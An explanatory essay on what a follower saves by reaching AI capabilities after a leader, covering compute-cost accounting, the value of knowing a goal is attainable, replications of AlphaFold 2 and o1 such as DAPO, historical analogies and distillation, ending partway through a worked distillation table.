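# The fast-follower advantage in AI development

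## What does the first developer pay for that a follower can avoid?

The fast-follower advantage is what a developer can save by reaching a capability after another developer has. The first developer, the leader, has to find out whether the capability is attainable and which methods produce it, and it pays for the attempts that fail. A follower starts with some of those answers. It can also read the leader's papers, use its products, hire its staff, and train its own model on text that the leader's model produces. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, the first "reasoning model", which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Several other developers had reasoning models within months, sometimes with several times less training compute, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs and costs of AI.

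How much a follower saves affects how long a lead lasts and whether anyone recovers the cost of a discovery. Developers publish little about their costs, so most figures are outsiders' estimates. The companies that do comment usually have a stake in the answer.

### How developers make a language model

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, a word or part of a word, using millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these parameters in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs trillions of tokens through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its prediction of each one. The resulting model continues a text fluently but follows instructions poorly. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts at a task, a checker scores them,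 and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Engineers call the stages after pre-training "post-training".

All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation, which analysts count in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. One Nvidia H100, the chip that serves as the industry's yardstick, can on paper perform 1,979 trillion of them a second at 8-bit precision, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes, and half as many at the 16-bit precision common in training. Real runs reach only a fraction of that, because chips wait for data and for one another. To turn FLOP into money, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

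cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The assumed utilisation is 15–35% for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and lower for reinforcement learning. The assumed price is $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 11 million chip-hours and costs about $22 million. That is the low end of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024.

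The Allen Institute for AI has documented one complete example, the Olmo 3 family. For the version with 32 billion parameters, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days of pre-training, most of it on 1,024 chips, and about nine days of post-training, for a total of $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. The nine days include repeated passes through each stage at different settings, so even a single model's schedule includes some searching. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop the same family, finds that reinforcement learning spends most of its time and energy generating attempts rather than updating the parameters. It also reports about 4.9 million chip-hours on a supercomputer to produce synthetic data, meaning training text that models write. The $2.75 million leaves this out and covers only about 1.4 million chip-hours. The supercomputer's chips are slower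 and the data served the whole family, so the hours are not directly comparable, but the omission is clearly large.

### Experiments and the final run

The final training run produces the released model. Before it, a developer trains small models to compare methods, checks whether the best methods still work best at a larger scale, generates data, rehearses the big run, and trains some models that it never releases. Denain and Wu estimated how three companies divided the money. For OpenAI, they relied on press reports and earlier Epoch work. The other two, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The last column below is calculated from the shares.

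| Developer | Spending period | R&D compute | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 – Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 – H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |

All three shares are uncertain. The OpenAI total comes from documents that investors saw in September 2024, which were partly projections. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research compute spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and so counted $2 billion for research compute; four years would raise the total to $7 billion and lower the final runs' share to about 7%. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo family it drops to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, and this is a lower bound because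 the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's total covers only rented compute, so its true share is probably lower than the table shows. All three shares measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Still, the errors would have to be very large, and all in one direction, to make the final run the main expense at any of the three. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the pattern has held at today's budgets. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates from the filing that at least $5.9 billion of the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute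 in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. The filing does not divide that sum between experiments and final runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts research and development at about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, but its split within that half still dates from 2024.

The cost of the final training run can fall while spending on experiments rises. Before reasoning models, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that new reinforcement-learning techniques achieve the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needs $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute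 nevertheless grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Expensive experiments may be what made the final run cheap, so a follower that looks only at the cost of the leader's run will underestimate what the leader paid.

### The leader's bill and the follower's

A simple account keeps these quantities apart. Let S be the cost of search, including the failures, and R the cost of the final run. The leader pays

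S + R

and a follower that reaches the same capability pays

sS + rR + A

where s and r are the shares of each cost that it still has to bear, and A is the price of acquiring the leader's knowledge or outputs: fees for using its model, salaries for people who know the method, the labour of working through its papers.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the leader pays S = 3 for search and R = 1 for the final run, a total of 4. The follower pays a fraction s = 0.3 of the search cost and r = 0.4 of the run cost, plus an added cost of A = 0.05. Its total is 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 1.35, or about 34% of what the leader pays. Most of the saving comes from search, where the follower saves 2.1, compared with 0.6 on the final run. If it had to repeat the whole search and saved only on the run, it would pay 3.45, or 86%.

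Dividing the follower's bill by the leader's makes the dependence explicit. With f for the final run's share of the leader's spending, the ratio is

s(1 − f) + rf + A ÷ (S + R)

When f is small, the ratio is close to s, whatever the value of r. With f at OpenAI's estimated 9.6%, and leaving out A, the invented values of s and r give a ratio of 31%. A follower that cut its final run to 40% but skipped no experiments would save less than 6% of the total. Whether following is cheap therefore depends mainly on how much search a follower can skip, which is also what outsiders find hardest to observe.

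A follower can lower s and r by knowing that the goal is attainable, learning the leader's method, or training on the leader's outputs. Suppose that four methods look equally promising but only one works. A leader that tests them one after another runs two and a half tests on average. A follower that knows only that the leader succeeded expects to run just as many, but it no longer risks paying for a goal that none of the four can reach, and it can commit money and staff at once. A follower that also knows which method worked needs only one test. Even then, s stays above zero, because leaders leave a good deal out of what they publish. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), written by engineers who build open models, remarks that published reports show only what worked, without the debugging and failed runs. Training on the leader's outputs lowers r because answers from a stronger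 model replace part of the data and trial and error that the follower's own run would need. It also lowers s, because a developer that can copy good answers has less need to discover how to produce them.

Denain and Wu tried to detect these savings from outside. They reasoned that a company that skips experiments should devote a larger share of its R&D compute to final runs than a leader does. MiniMax's share is higher than OpenAI's and Z.ai's is about the same, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The cost account suggests that the test is weak even with perfect data, because the follower's share, rR ÷ (sS + rR + A), rises above the leader's only if s falls further than r. If both fall to 0.3 and A is negligible, the follower spends 30% as much as the leader, in the same proportions. Z.ai's figure is therefore compatible with large savings or none. The two Chinese companies'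 accounts do show that they pay for a great deal of experimentation of their own.

The account simplifies in two ways that matter for any real estimate. First, a laboratory's experiments serve later models as well as the next release, so the S assigned to any one capability is partly a matter of convention. Second, compute is only part of S, because researchers' salaries also pay for search. Where Epoch AI could break down the spending of MiniMax and Z.ai, staff was a separate category.

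### Copying and waiting

A follower also saves without copying, because methods, data and chips improve every year and a developer that trains later uses the better ones. In an essay, Epoch AI defines software progress as the fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Its best guess is that this compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. When some model already has the capability, this yearly fall is called catch-up progress. At tenfold a year, a six-month delay cuts the compute for a final run by a factor of about 3.2; across the range, the factor runs from 1.4 to 7. At the tenfold rate, a follower would reach the r of 0.4 in the invented example by waiting less than five months, without reading papers or copying outputs.

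So cheaper results a few months later are poor evidence of copying on their own. The saving comes from waiting if it would remain even with the leader's model and methods kept entirely secret.

Real data seldom separate what a follower gains by waiting from what it gains by copying. Training on the outputs of stronger models helps raise measured software progress, so the tenfold rate already includes some copying, though a few of the studies behind it tried to exclude models trained this way and still found fast rates. The gain also varies between developers, because some methods save more in larger runs. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6 times as compute-efficient as an older design at a small scale and 26 times as efficient at a scale thirty times larger. The gain from waiting is easier to isolate in hardware.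 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which rated compute grew only 2.6-fold. Generating attempts accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning, so a later run probably gets more attempts from the same rated compute.

The leader also benefits from the improvements a follower gains by waiting. As Epoch AI observes in *Keeping up with the GPTs*, if both sides adopt an improvement, a tenfold compute gap stays tenfold. Everyone can then match existing capabilities with less compute, and the leader uses the gain to develop more advanced ones. Copying can favour the follower specifically, and it is the only one of the two savings that a leader could hope to prevent by keeping secrets or restricting access to its models' outputs.

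### Two ways to state a follower's position

Two measures of a follower's position are its costs relative to the leader's for the same capability and its lag, which is how long after the leader it reaches that capability. For example, Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. Spending more does little to shorten the lag below a certain minimum, because even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would have to do its own training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months, and the leader would keep working in the meantime.

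When the frontier moves fast, a follower can spend far less than the leader and still be only a short time behind. Suppose that capability depends only on compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, that leader and follower use equally good methods at any date, and that the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. If a leader's training compute grows at that pace and methods improve tenfold a year, its effective compute grows fortyfold a year, and the follower is seven and a half months behind. The low guess for software progress gives a lag of thirteen months, and the high guess gives five. These figures are illustrative, and the follower may do a good deal of copying to match the leader's methods.

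The same calculation shows that the phrase "a tenth of the cost" is ambiguous. The follower has a tenth of the compute that the leader has today. But the leader first reached the capability in question seven and a half months ago, when it had less than half its current compute, so the follower matches that result with about a quarter of what the leader used at the time. Only the quarter measures how much less compute the follower needed because it came second, since the tenth compares it with a leader that has since moved beyond that capability.

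## What do followers learn from a leader's announcements, papers, products and staff?

How much a follower saves by knowing that a capability is attainable depends on how likely the search for it was to fail.

### The value of knowing that a goal is attainable

Suppose a developer can think of ten approaches to a problem, and each costs 1 unit to test. With probability 0.3, exactly one of the ten works, and the developer has no idea which. With probability 0.7, none works. The developer tests one approach at a time and stops when one works.

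If one approach works, the developer finds it after 5.5 tests on average, the mean of the numbers from 1 to 10. If none works, it pays for all ten tests. Its expected spending is

0.3 × 5.5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.65

Such a search uses 8.65 units on average and succeeds only three times in ten, so the spending per success is 8.65 ÷ 0.3, or about 29 units. A follower that knows one of the ten approaches works expects to spend 5.5 units. If hints from the leader also rule out six of the wrong approaches, it expects to spend 2.5 units, and if it knows which approach works, it spends 1 unit.

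About 23 of the 29 units go to searches that find nothing. Knowing that the goal is attainable saves a follower those 23 units in this example, while the hints save only another 3. But the 23 units may not appear in the leader's accounts for the project, because other developers may have run the failed searches, or the leader may have run them in projects with other goals. The successful search took 5.5 units on average, and a follower that knows only that it succeeded will use as many. Following therefore takes far fewer units than leading if the failed searches are counted, but no fewer than the successful search alone.

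A leader's success also makes others more willing to start. Before anyone has succeeded, the search is worthwhile on average only if success is worth more than 29 units. Afterwards, the threshold falls to 5.5 units, so a capability worth 10 units would justify the search for a follower but not for a leader. A follower also has more reason to persist. After nine failed tests, it would know that the tenth approach works, while a leader would put the chance at about 4%.

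The example assumes that the leader's method will also work for the follower, which is doubtful if the method needs more compute than the follower has. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors in 2026 that he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported his leaked remarks. Suppose a follower estimates a 60% chance that the leader's method works at a scale the follower can reach. Its spending per success is then (0.6 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 10) ÷ 0.6, or about 12 units, which is less than half the spending for an uninformed search but more than double the 5.5 units in the example.

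The example's results also depend on other assumptions. More than one approach may work, and if two of the ten do, the average search takes 3.7 tests for both leader and follower. The leader's method may be missing from the follower's list. A follower in a hurry may test all ten approaches at once and use 10 units instead of 5.5, in which case hints that leave four candidates save it 6 units instead of 3. The example also assumes that every test shows clearly whether an approach works. In practice, a good method can fail because engineers make a small mistake implementing it, and a follower that does not know which method the leader used may discard the right one.

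### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and biologists had tried for decades to predict the shape from the chain. In 2020 Google's laboratory DeepMind entered AlphaFold 2 in CASP14, a blind test on proteins whose structures had not yet been published. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold 2's median error was 0.96 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångström), while the next best method's was 2.8 ångström.

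DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2's results at a conference in late 2020 but did not publish a full description until 15 July 2021. On the same day, David Baker's group at the University of Washington published RoseTTAFold, a system built on similar ideas that it had posted as a preprint a month earlier. Epoch AI treats this as evidence that followers can reproduce a breakthrough within about seven months from limited public information.

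*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists five features of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind had described at the conference. For example, the network started from the raw sequences of related proteins instead of statistics computed from them, and DeepMind trained the whole network together, from the input sequence to the final coordinates. Baker's group built networks that combined the five features in different ways and tried many schemes for passing information between the parts. It then added a third track, its own idea, that works on three-dimensional coordinates alongside the other two. The group knew that the goal was attainable and had a much shorter list of designs to try, but it still had a good deal of searching to do.

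| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average TM-score on CASP14 targets | 90.2% | 80.3% |
| Training hardware and time | 128 TPU v3 cores, about 11 days | 64 Nvidia V100 chips, four weeks |
| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

The TM-score measures how closely a predicted shape matches the real one, with 100% for a perfect match. Epoch AI read both scores off a published chart and made both compute estimates. The estimate for RoseTTAFold depends heavily on the assumed chip speed. It implies that a V100 can perform about 30 trillion operations a second, its ordinary 16-bit speed. The same calculation gives nearly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, about twice the figure for AlphaFold 2, if it uses the 125 trillion that Nvidia advertises for the chip's specialised matrix units. The comparison therefore cannot show that the follower trained its model with less compute.

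RoseTTAFold needed less computing than DeepMind's system. DeepMind had reported running several chips for days to make a single prediction, while RoseTTAFold took about ten minutes on one gaming chip for a protein of moderate size, after a search of about an hour and a half for related sequences. Baek and colleagues give this smaller amount of computing as one possible reason for RoseTTAFold's lower accuracy, along with differences in design and a shortage of chip memory that limited the size of their models. UW Medicine's announcement, *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all*, claimed that its researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, a generous description given the ten-point gap in accuracy.

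"Our work is really based on their advances," Baker told the journal *Science*, as GeekWire reported. But his group had finished second at CASP14 and had worked on the problem for many years. The case therefore shows how quickly the second-best group in the field could follow, though it is little evidence of how a newcomer would have fared with the same hints.

### The replication of o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, showed competitors that reasoning models could work. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American secondary-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also named the main technique, large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's reasoning traces, and published sample traces for several hard problems. It reported that accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement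 learning and with more time to think, so competitors knew that both were worth spending compute on.

OpenAI withheld the algorithm, the training problems, the way it scored attempts and the amount of compute. Users saw a summary of each reasoning trace instead of the trace itself. OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the traces, including "competitive advantage" and its wish to monitor traces that it had not trained to look acceptable.

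Researchers outside OpenAI started from these hints. In October 2024 an academic team published *O1 Replication Journey* (2024), which said the team had too little information and too few resources to try to match o1. By November its sequel, *O1 Replication Journey -- Part 2* (2024), compared several attempts, including Kimi's k0Math, Skywork O1 and DeepSeek-R1-Lite. The companies were about as secretive as OpenAI. *Part 2* gave k0Math 16 and Skywork O1 0 on its openness scale, and gave the team's own project 79.

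Followers who knew that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning still had many possible methods to choose from. In *Scaling of Search and Learning*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2024) proposed reproducing o1 with four components: a starting model that already shows some human-like reasoning, a reward design, a search for better solutions, and learning from the results. DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, published in January 2025, described a simpler method. The first version, R1-Zero, used reinforcement learning alone, with rule-based rewards for a correct final answer and the right format. DeepSeek also reported two approaches that had not worked for it, a tree search over partial solutions and a reward model that scored each reasoning step. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a study of how research ideas develop, uses this report as a case with recorded failures. Such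 records help followers narrow down which methods to try.

R1 appeared a little over four months after o1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. OpenAI's announcement may not fully explain this speed, because DeepSeek was already working in the same direction. It had published GRPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm it used for R1, in early 2024, months before anyone outside OpenAI had seen o1. OpenAI has also alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed DeepSeek's later journal paper, said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that he could not rule this out for R1, but that other laboratories' replications suggest the published recipe works without such outputs.

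According to a word-of-mouth account that Epoch AI's essay considers plausible, Anthropic was much faster, reimplementing reasoning models about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1. No document supports this account, and Anthropic released its first reasoning model only in February 2025. Even if the account is true, two weeks would understate the lag between the companies, because OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time before announcing it.

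### The Soviet bomb and the four-minute mile

Neither case shows how much a follower gains just from knowing that the leader succeeded, because the leader also gave hints. The Soviet atomic bomb is a better case, since historians know roughly what Soviet physicists learned and when.

In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. The Soviet Union began a small project the following year, and Stalin made the bomb a national priority after the destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945. That same month the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of its project that described how to produce the nuclear material but left out the weapon's design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had already given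 Soviet agents much of the missing information, including a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of that design.

Historians such as David Holloway, whose *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) is a standard account, estimate that espionage saved the Soviet bomb program a year or two. Soviet physicists had their own lighter and more powerful design, which they tested in 1951, so they could evidently have built a bomb without copying the American one. The stolen design mainly spared them the risk of a failed first attempt.

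Nobody has a comparable estimate for the value of knowing that a bomb was possible. Hiroshima showed that it was and helped persuade Stalin to pay for a huge programme, as the search example predicts. But the two kinds of knowledge overlapped, because Soviet spies had reported as early as 1941 that British scientists thought a bomb feasible. Followers also needed more than knowledge. The Soviet Union was short of uranium and had to build an industry to process it, and Britain did not test a bomb until October 1952, even though some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

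Writers on innovation often illustrate the same effect with the four-minute mile. In the popular version, runners believed that nobody could run a mile in under four minutes until Roger Bannister did it in May 1954, and many others soon followed. Epoch AI uses the term "four minute mile" effects for cases in which one laboratory's breakthrough leads others to put great effort into repeating it, but it does not check the story against running records.

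There is little evidence that Bannister's four-minute mile removed a psychological barrier for other runners. John Landy of Australia beat his time 46 days later, but Landy had been running close to 4:02 since 1952 and was already trying to break four minutes. Nobody else did so in the twelve months after Bannister's race. The next three men all did it in a single race in London at the end of May 1955, and one of them, Chris Chataway, had been a pacemaker for Bannister. Two Swedish runners had repeatedly lowered the world record during the war, and it had stood at 4:01.4 since 1945, so fast times in the mid-1950s need no psychological explanation. Runners also knew how to train for a faster mile, and Bannister's success did not show them which methods to avoid. In AI and in the bomb project, proof of success could matter because it helped people decide where to put money and staff.

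### Papers

A published method seems like the most useful hint a follower could get, since it should leave the follower with only one method to test. Several teams tried to follow DeepSeek's R1 report, so we can check this against their results.

*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, describes one attempt to reproduce DeepSeek's results. The team applied GRPO to Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and scored 30 on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47 with the same starting model. They suspect that DeepSeek left out important details. They eventually reached 50, in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used, by fixing problems that DeepSeek's published description did not cover.

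GRPO itself is simple. For each training problem the model writes a group of answers, a program gives each answer a reward r, and the training program computes the answer's advantage:

advantage = (r − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 answers are right, and the reward is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.87, so each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This happens with more problems as training proceeds, leaving fewer useful examples in each step. DAPO therefore discarded problems that the model solved every time or never, and kept sampling until it had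 a full batch of the rest. This change raised the score by 8 points.

The other fixes were smaller. The program cut off answers that exceeded a maximum length and penalised them as wrong, even when their reasoning was sound. Ignoring these answers added 6 points, and a graduated penalty for excessive length later added 3. A common safeguard lets a token's probability rise by at most 20% in one update, so a token with a 1% chance can reach only 1.2%. This left the model little room to try unusual steps, and raising the limit to 28% added 2 points. Changing the weight given to long answers added 1 point.

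The team introduced the fixes one after another, so the points credited to each depend partly on the order. It also worked only on mathematics and had its own system to promote. Its suspicion about DeepSeek may be unfair, because differences in training data could explain some of the original gap. But the fixes added 20 points in total, more than the 17-point gap between the first run and DeepSeek's result. A team that stopped after the first run could have concluded that the published method did not work.

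Training data is the most obvious omission. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the replications, lists 17,000 training problems for DAPO and 130,000 for a small model from Xiaomi, but has no figure for DeepSeek-R1. Followers had to collect their own problems with checkable answers. The DAPO team did this by scraping websites, annotating by hand and rewriting problems so that each answer was a whole number.

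Papers also contain wrong claims. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-tested several published recipes that applied reinforcement learning to a small model from DeepSeek's R1 family. One of them, OpenRS, had reported gains of 10–15% on mathematics benchmarks, but the re-test found no statistically significant gain. Two others improved scores on the 2024 AIME problems but not significantly on the 2025 ones, a sign that they had adapted to a familiar test. Only one recipe, DeepScaleR, gave robust improvements. A follower therefore has to test published methods to find out which ones work.

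### Products and downloadable models

Even without a paper, a competitor can test a product to measure which tasks the model solves and how quickly it answers. Epoch AI, for instance, infers from the speed of OpenAI's "mini" models that they probably have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI derived them from. The developer Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that o1 customers pay for reasoning tokens they cannot read. But the bill still shows how many tokens the model used, and so roughly how much reasoning OpenAI allots to a hard problem.

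Observing how a leader's product behaves helps a follower set a target and rule out some explanations of how the leader reached it. It seldom identifies the method, because different training procedures can produce similar behaviour. The follower can get much more from the product by collecting its answers and training a model on them, which transfers part of the capability without revealing how the leader achieved it.

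In spring 2026, Anthropic accidentally leaked the full source code of Claude Code, its programming assistant, as thezvi noted in *AI #162*. Rivals could read how Anthropic's engineers instruct the model and connect it to tools. The code did not include the model's parameters or training procedure.

An open-weight model gives followers its parameters, so they can run it, count its layers, see which design the developer chose and train it further. They don't need a training run of their own to get the capabilities it already has. DAPO skipped pre-training because Alibaba had released Qwen2.5-32B, and DAPO's result could be compared with DeepSeek's because both used that model.

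R1's parameters don't show what problems its developer had in training or which experiments failed, and someone who downloads them would need to know both to build a better successor from scratch. The release still influenced other developers. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* credits it with giving other Chinese developers, most of whom had kept their models closed, a clear pattern to follow. Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models, so it has an interest in this account. Epoch AI notes that Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, cited DeepSeek when it made its ERNIE 4.5 model open.

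### Staff and tacit knowledge

Some knowledge stays with the people who did the work. Philosophers and sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill and judgement that a person can use but has not written down, and perhaps could not. In 1974, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found that none succeeded from published descriptions alone, and that every laboratory that did succeed had been in personal contact with a group that already had a working laser.

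An AI researcher who changes employers carries this kind of knowledge, along with facts that the old employer never published. Core Memory's podcast interview with OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), describes a laboratory of 500 people that faces constant attempts to recruit its staff and ranks about 300 internal projects to decide which ones get compute. Someone who took part in that ranking would know which ideas OpenAI had tried and dropped, the information that papers most often omit. Trade-secret law forbids that person to take documents or code, but it is much harder to stop them from telling new colleagues that an experiment is not worth running.

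Hiring one person from the leader rarely gives a follower the whole capability. The leader keeps the training software, the data, the chips and the colleagues who understood the other parts of the system.

Staff moves do not clearly favour followers either. Epoch AI points out that some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI in France, while others move from universities and small laboratories to the richest companies. It estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch's author suspects that such pay helps explain why most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Informal talk between researchers also tends to favour the leaders, because it spreads most easily among people who live near one another and several of the leading companies are in the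 San Francisco Bay Area.

Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that the outside experts who test models for safety could carry secrets to rivals, according to *Контроль вместо безопасности*, an October 2026 RBC-Ukraine article that relays a Reuters report. The article describes a dispute over these evaluators. The measures under discussion include having company staff supervise them and banning them from working for competing laboratories at the same time.

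### Why followers need research of their own

The people best able to use a leader's knowledge tend to be those already doing similar work. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal made the general version of this argument in 1989 and 1990. They argued that a firm's research produces new knowledge and also builds "absorptive capacity", the ability to recognise useful outside knowledge, understand it and apply it. A firm that stops doing research and relies on others' discoveries gradually loses this ability. In data on American manufacturers, they found that firms spent relatively more on research in fields where outside knowledge was harder to absorb. This evidence is indirect, since they inferred learning from spending.

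The AI cases fit the argument that followers need expertise of their own to learn from a leader. Baker's group had the second-best system at CASP14 before it adopted DeepMind's ideas. DeepSeek had its own reinforcement-learning algorithm before OpenAI announced o1. The DAPO team recognized that its first result was poor and worked out why, which took skill in the technique it was trying to copy.

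Denain and Wu estimate from company accounts that MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) still spend more on experiments and other development work than on final training runs. Epoch AI concludes that copied knowledge does not let such companies do without experiments. The estimates support that conclusion, but the accounts do not separate experiments that repeat a leader's work from those that explore something new.

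### Copying in both directions

Leaders also copy followers. DeepSeek published GRPO and multi-head latent attention, a design that reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. Any competitor could adopt both. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) quoted one observer who said, a few days after R1's release in January 2025, that he would be "shocked" if American laboratories had not already implemented its techniques. He was guessing, and the companies have not disclosed what they took. DeepSeek had itself borrowed freely. Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reported that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said DeepSeek had added new ideas to other people's published work. Meta published its own models at the time, so his remark also defended the company's strategy.

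Epoch AI's main argument against expecting too much from replication rests on this exchange, because improvements that both sides adopt leave the compute gap unchanged. The essay's author also cites a rough estimate from the economics of innovation that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The author concedes that this is not directly comparable with compute, but doubts that an effect of that size could offset a tenfold disadvantage.

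The argument is about whether copying lets a follower with a tenth of the compute compete at the frontier. A follower that can't do so can still save most of the cost of reaching last year's capabilities. The two sides also may not contribute equally to the exchange. Epoch AI itself credits OpenAI and Google with the largest advances, including reasoning models, which suggests that the more expensive discoveries have flowed mainly from leaders to followers.

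### How much leaders still publish

The leading American companies now publish far less about their methods than they used to. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its design and the make-up of its training data. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 withheld all of these, along with the amount of compute, citing competition and safety. By 2026 this had become normal. Stanford University's AI Index for that year found that the most advanced models were the least transparent and that their developers disclosed little about how they trained them, according to an Axios report summarised in Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026).

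One exception came in November 2026, when OpenAI released figures on its progress in pre-training and an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling for common limits across the industry. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as calling this "a lot of transparency". Such figures show competitors how fast OpenAI is moving, which may affect what they attempt, but not how to reproduce its progress.

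Developers behind the frontier now publish much of the detailed research. DeepSeek described its recipe and some of its failures, the DAPO team released its code and data, and the Allen Institute documented the development of Olmo 3. A follower that starts today can learn much about how to build a reasoning model like those of early 2025. It depends more on the leaders' products and former staff to learn what the leaders have discovered since then.

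## How does training on a stronger model's outputs work, and what does it transfer?

In distillation, one model, the student, learns from the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique is older than today's language models, and companies first used it to shrink their own models.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The name "distillation" comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean's *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). The three Google researchers wanted small models that were cheap enough to serve to many users but nearly as accurate as large ones. They noticed that the probabilities a model gives to wrong answers contain useful information. An image model may give a picture of a BMW a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller chance of being a carrot. A student model trained on these probabilities learns which things resemble each other, which it would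 not learn from a label such as "car".

A model first computes a score, called a logit, for every possible answer. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities q:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

T is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together, so that the small ones become large enough to influence training. Take a language model that has to continue "The cat slept on the" and knows only three words:

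| | sofa | roof | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's logits | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 1 | 87.6% | 11.9% | 0.6% |
| Teacher's probabilities at T = 2 | 69.0% | 25.4% | 5.7% |
| Student's logits | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Student's probabilities at T = 2 | 62.9% | 14.0% | 23.1% |

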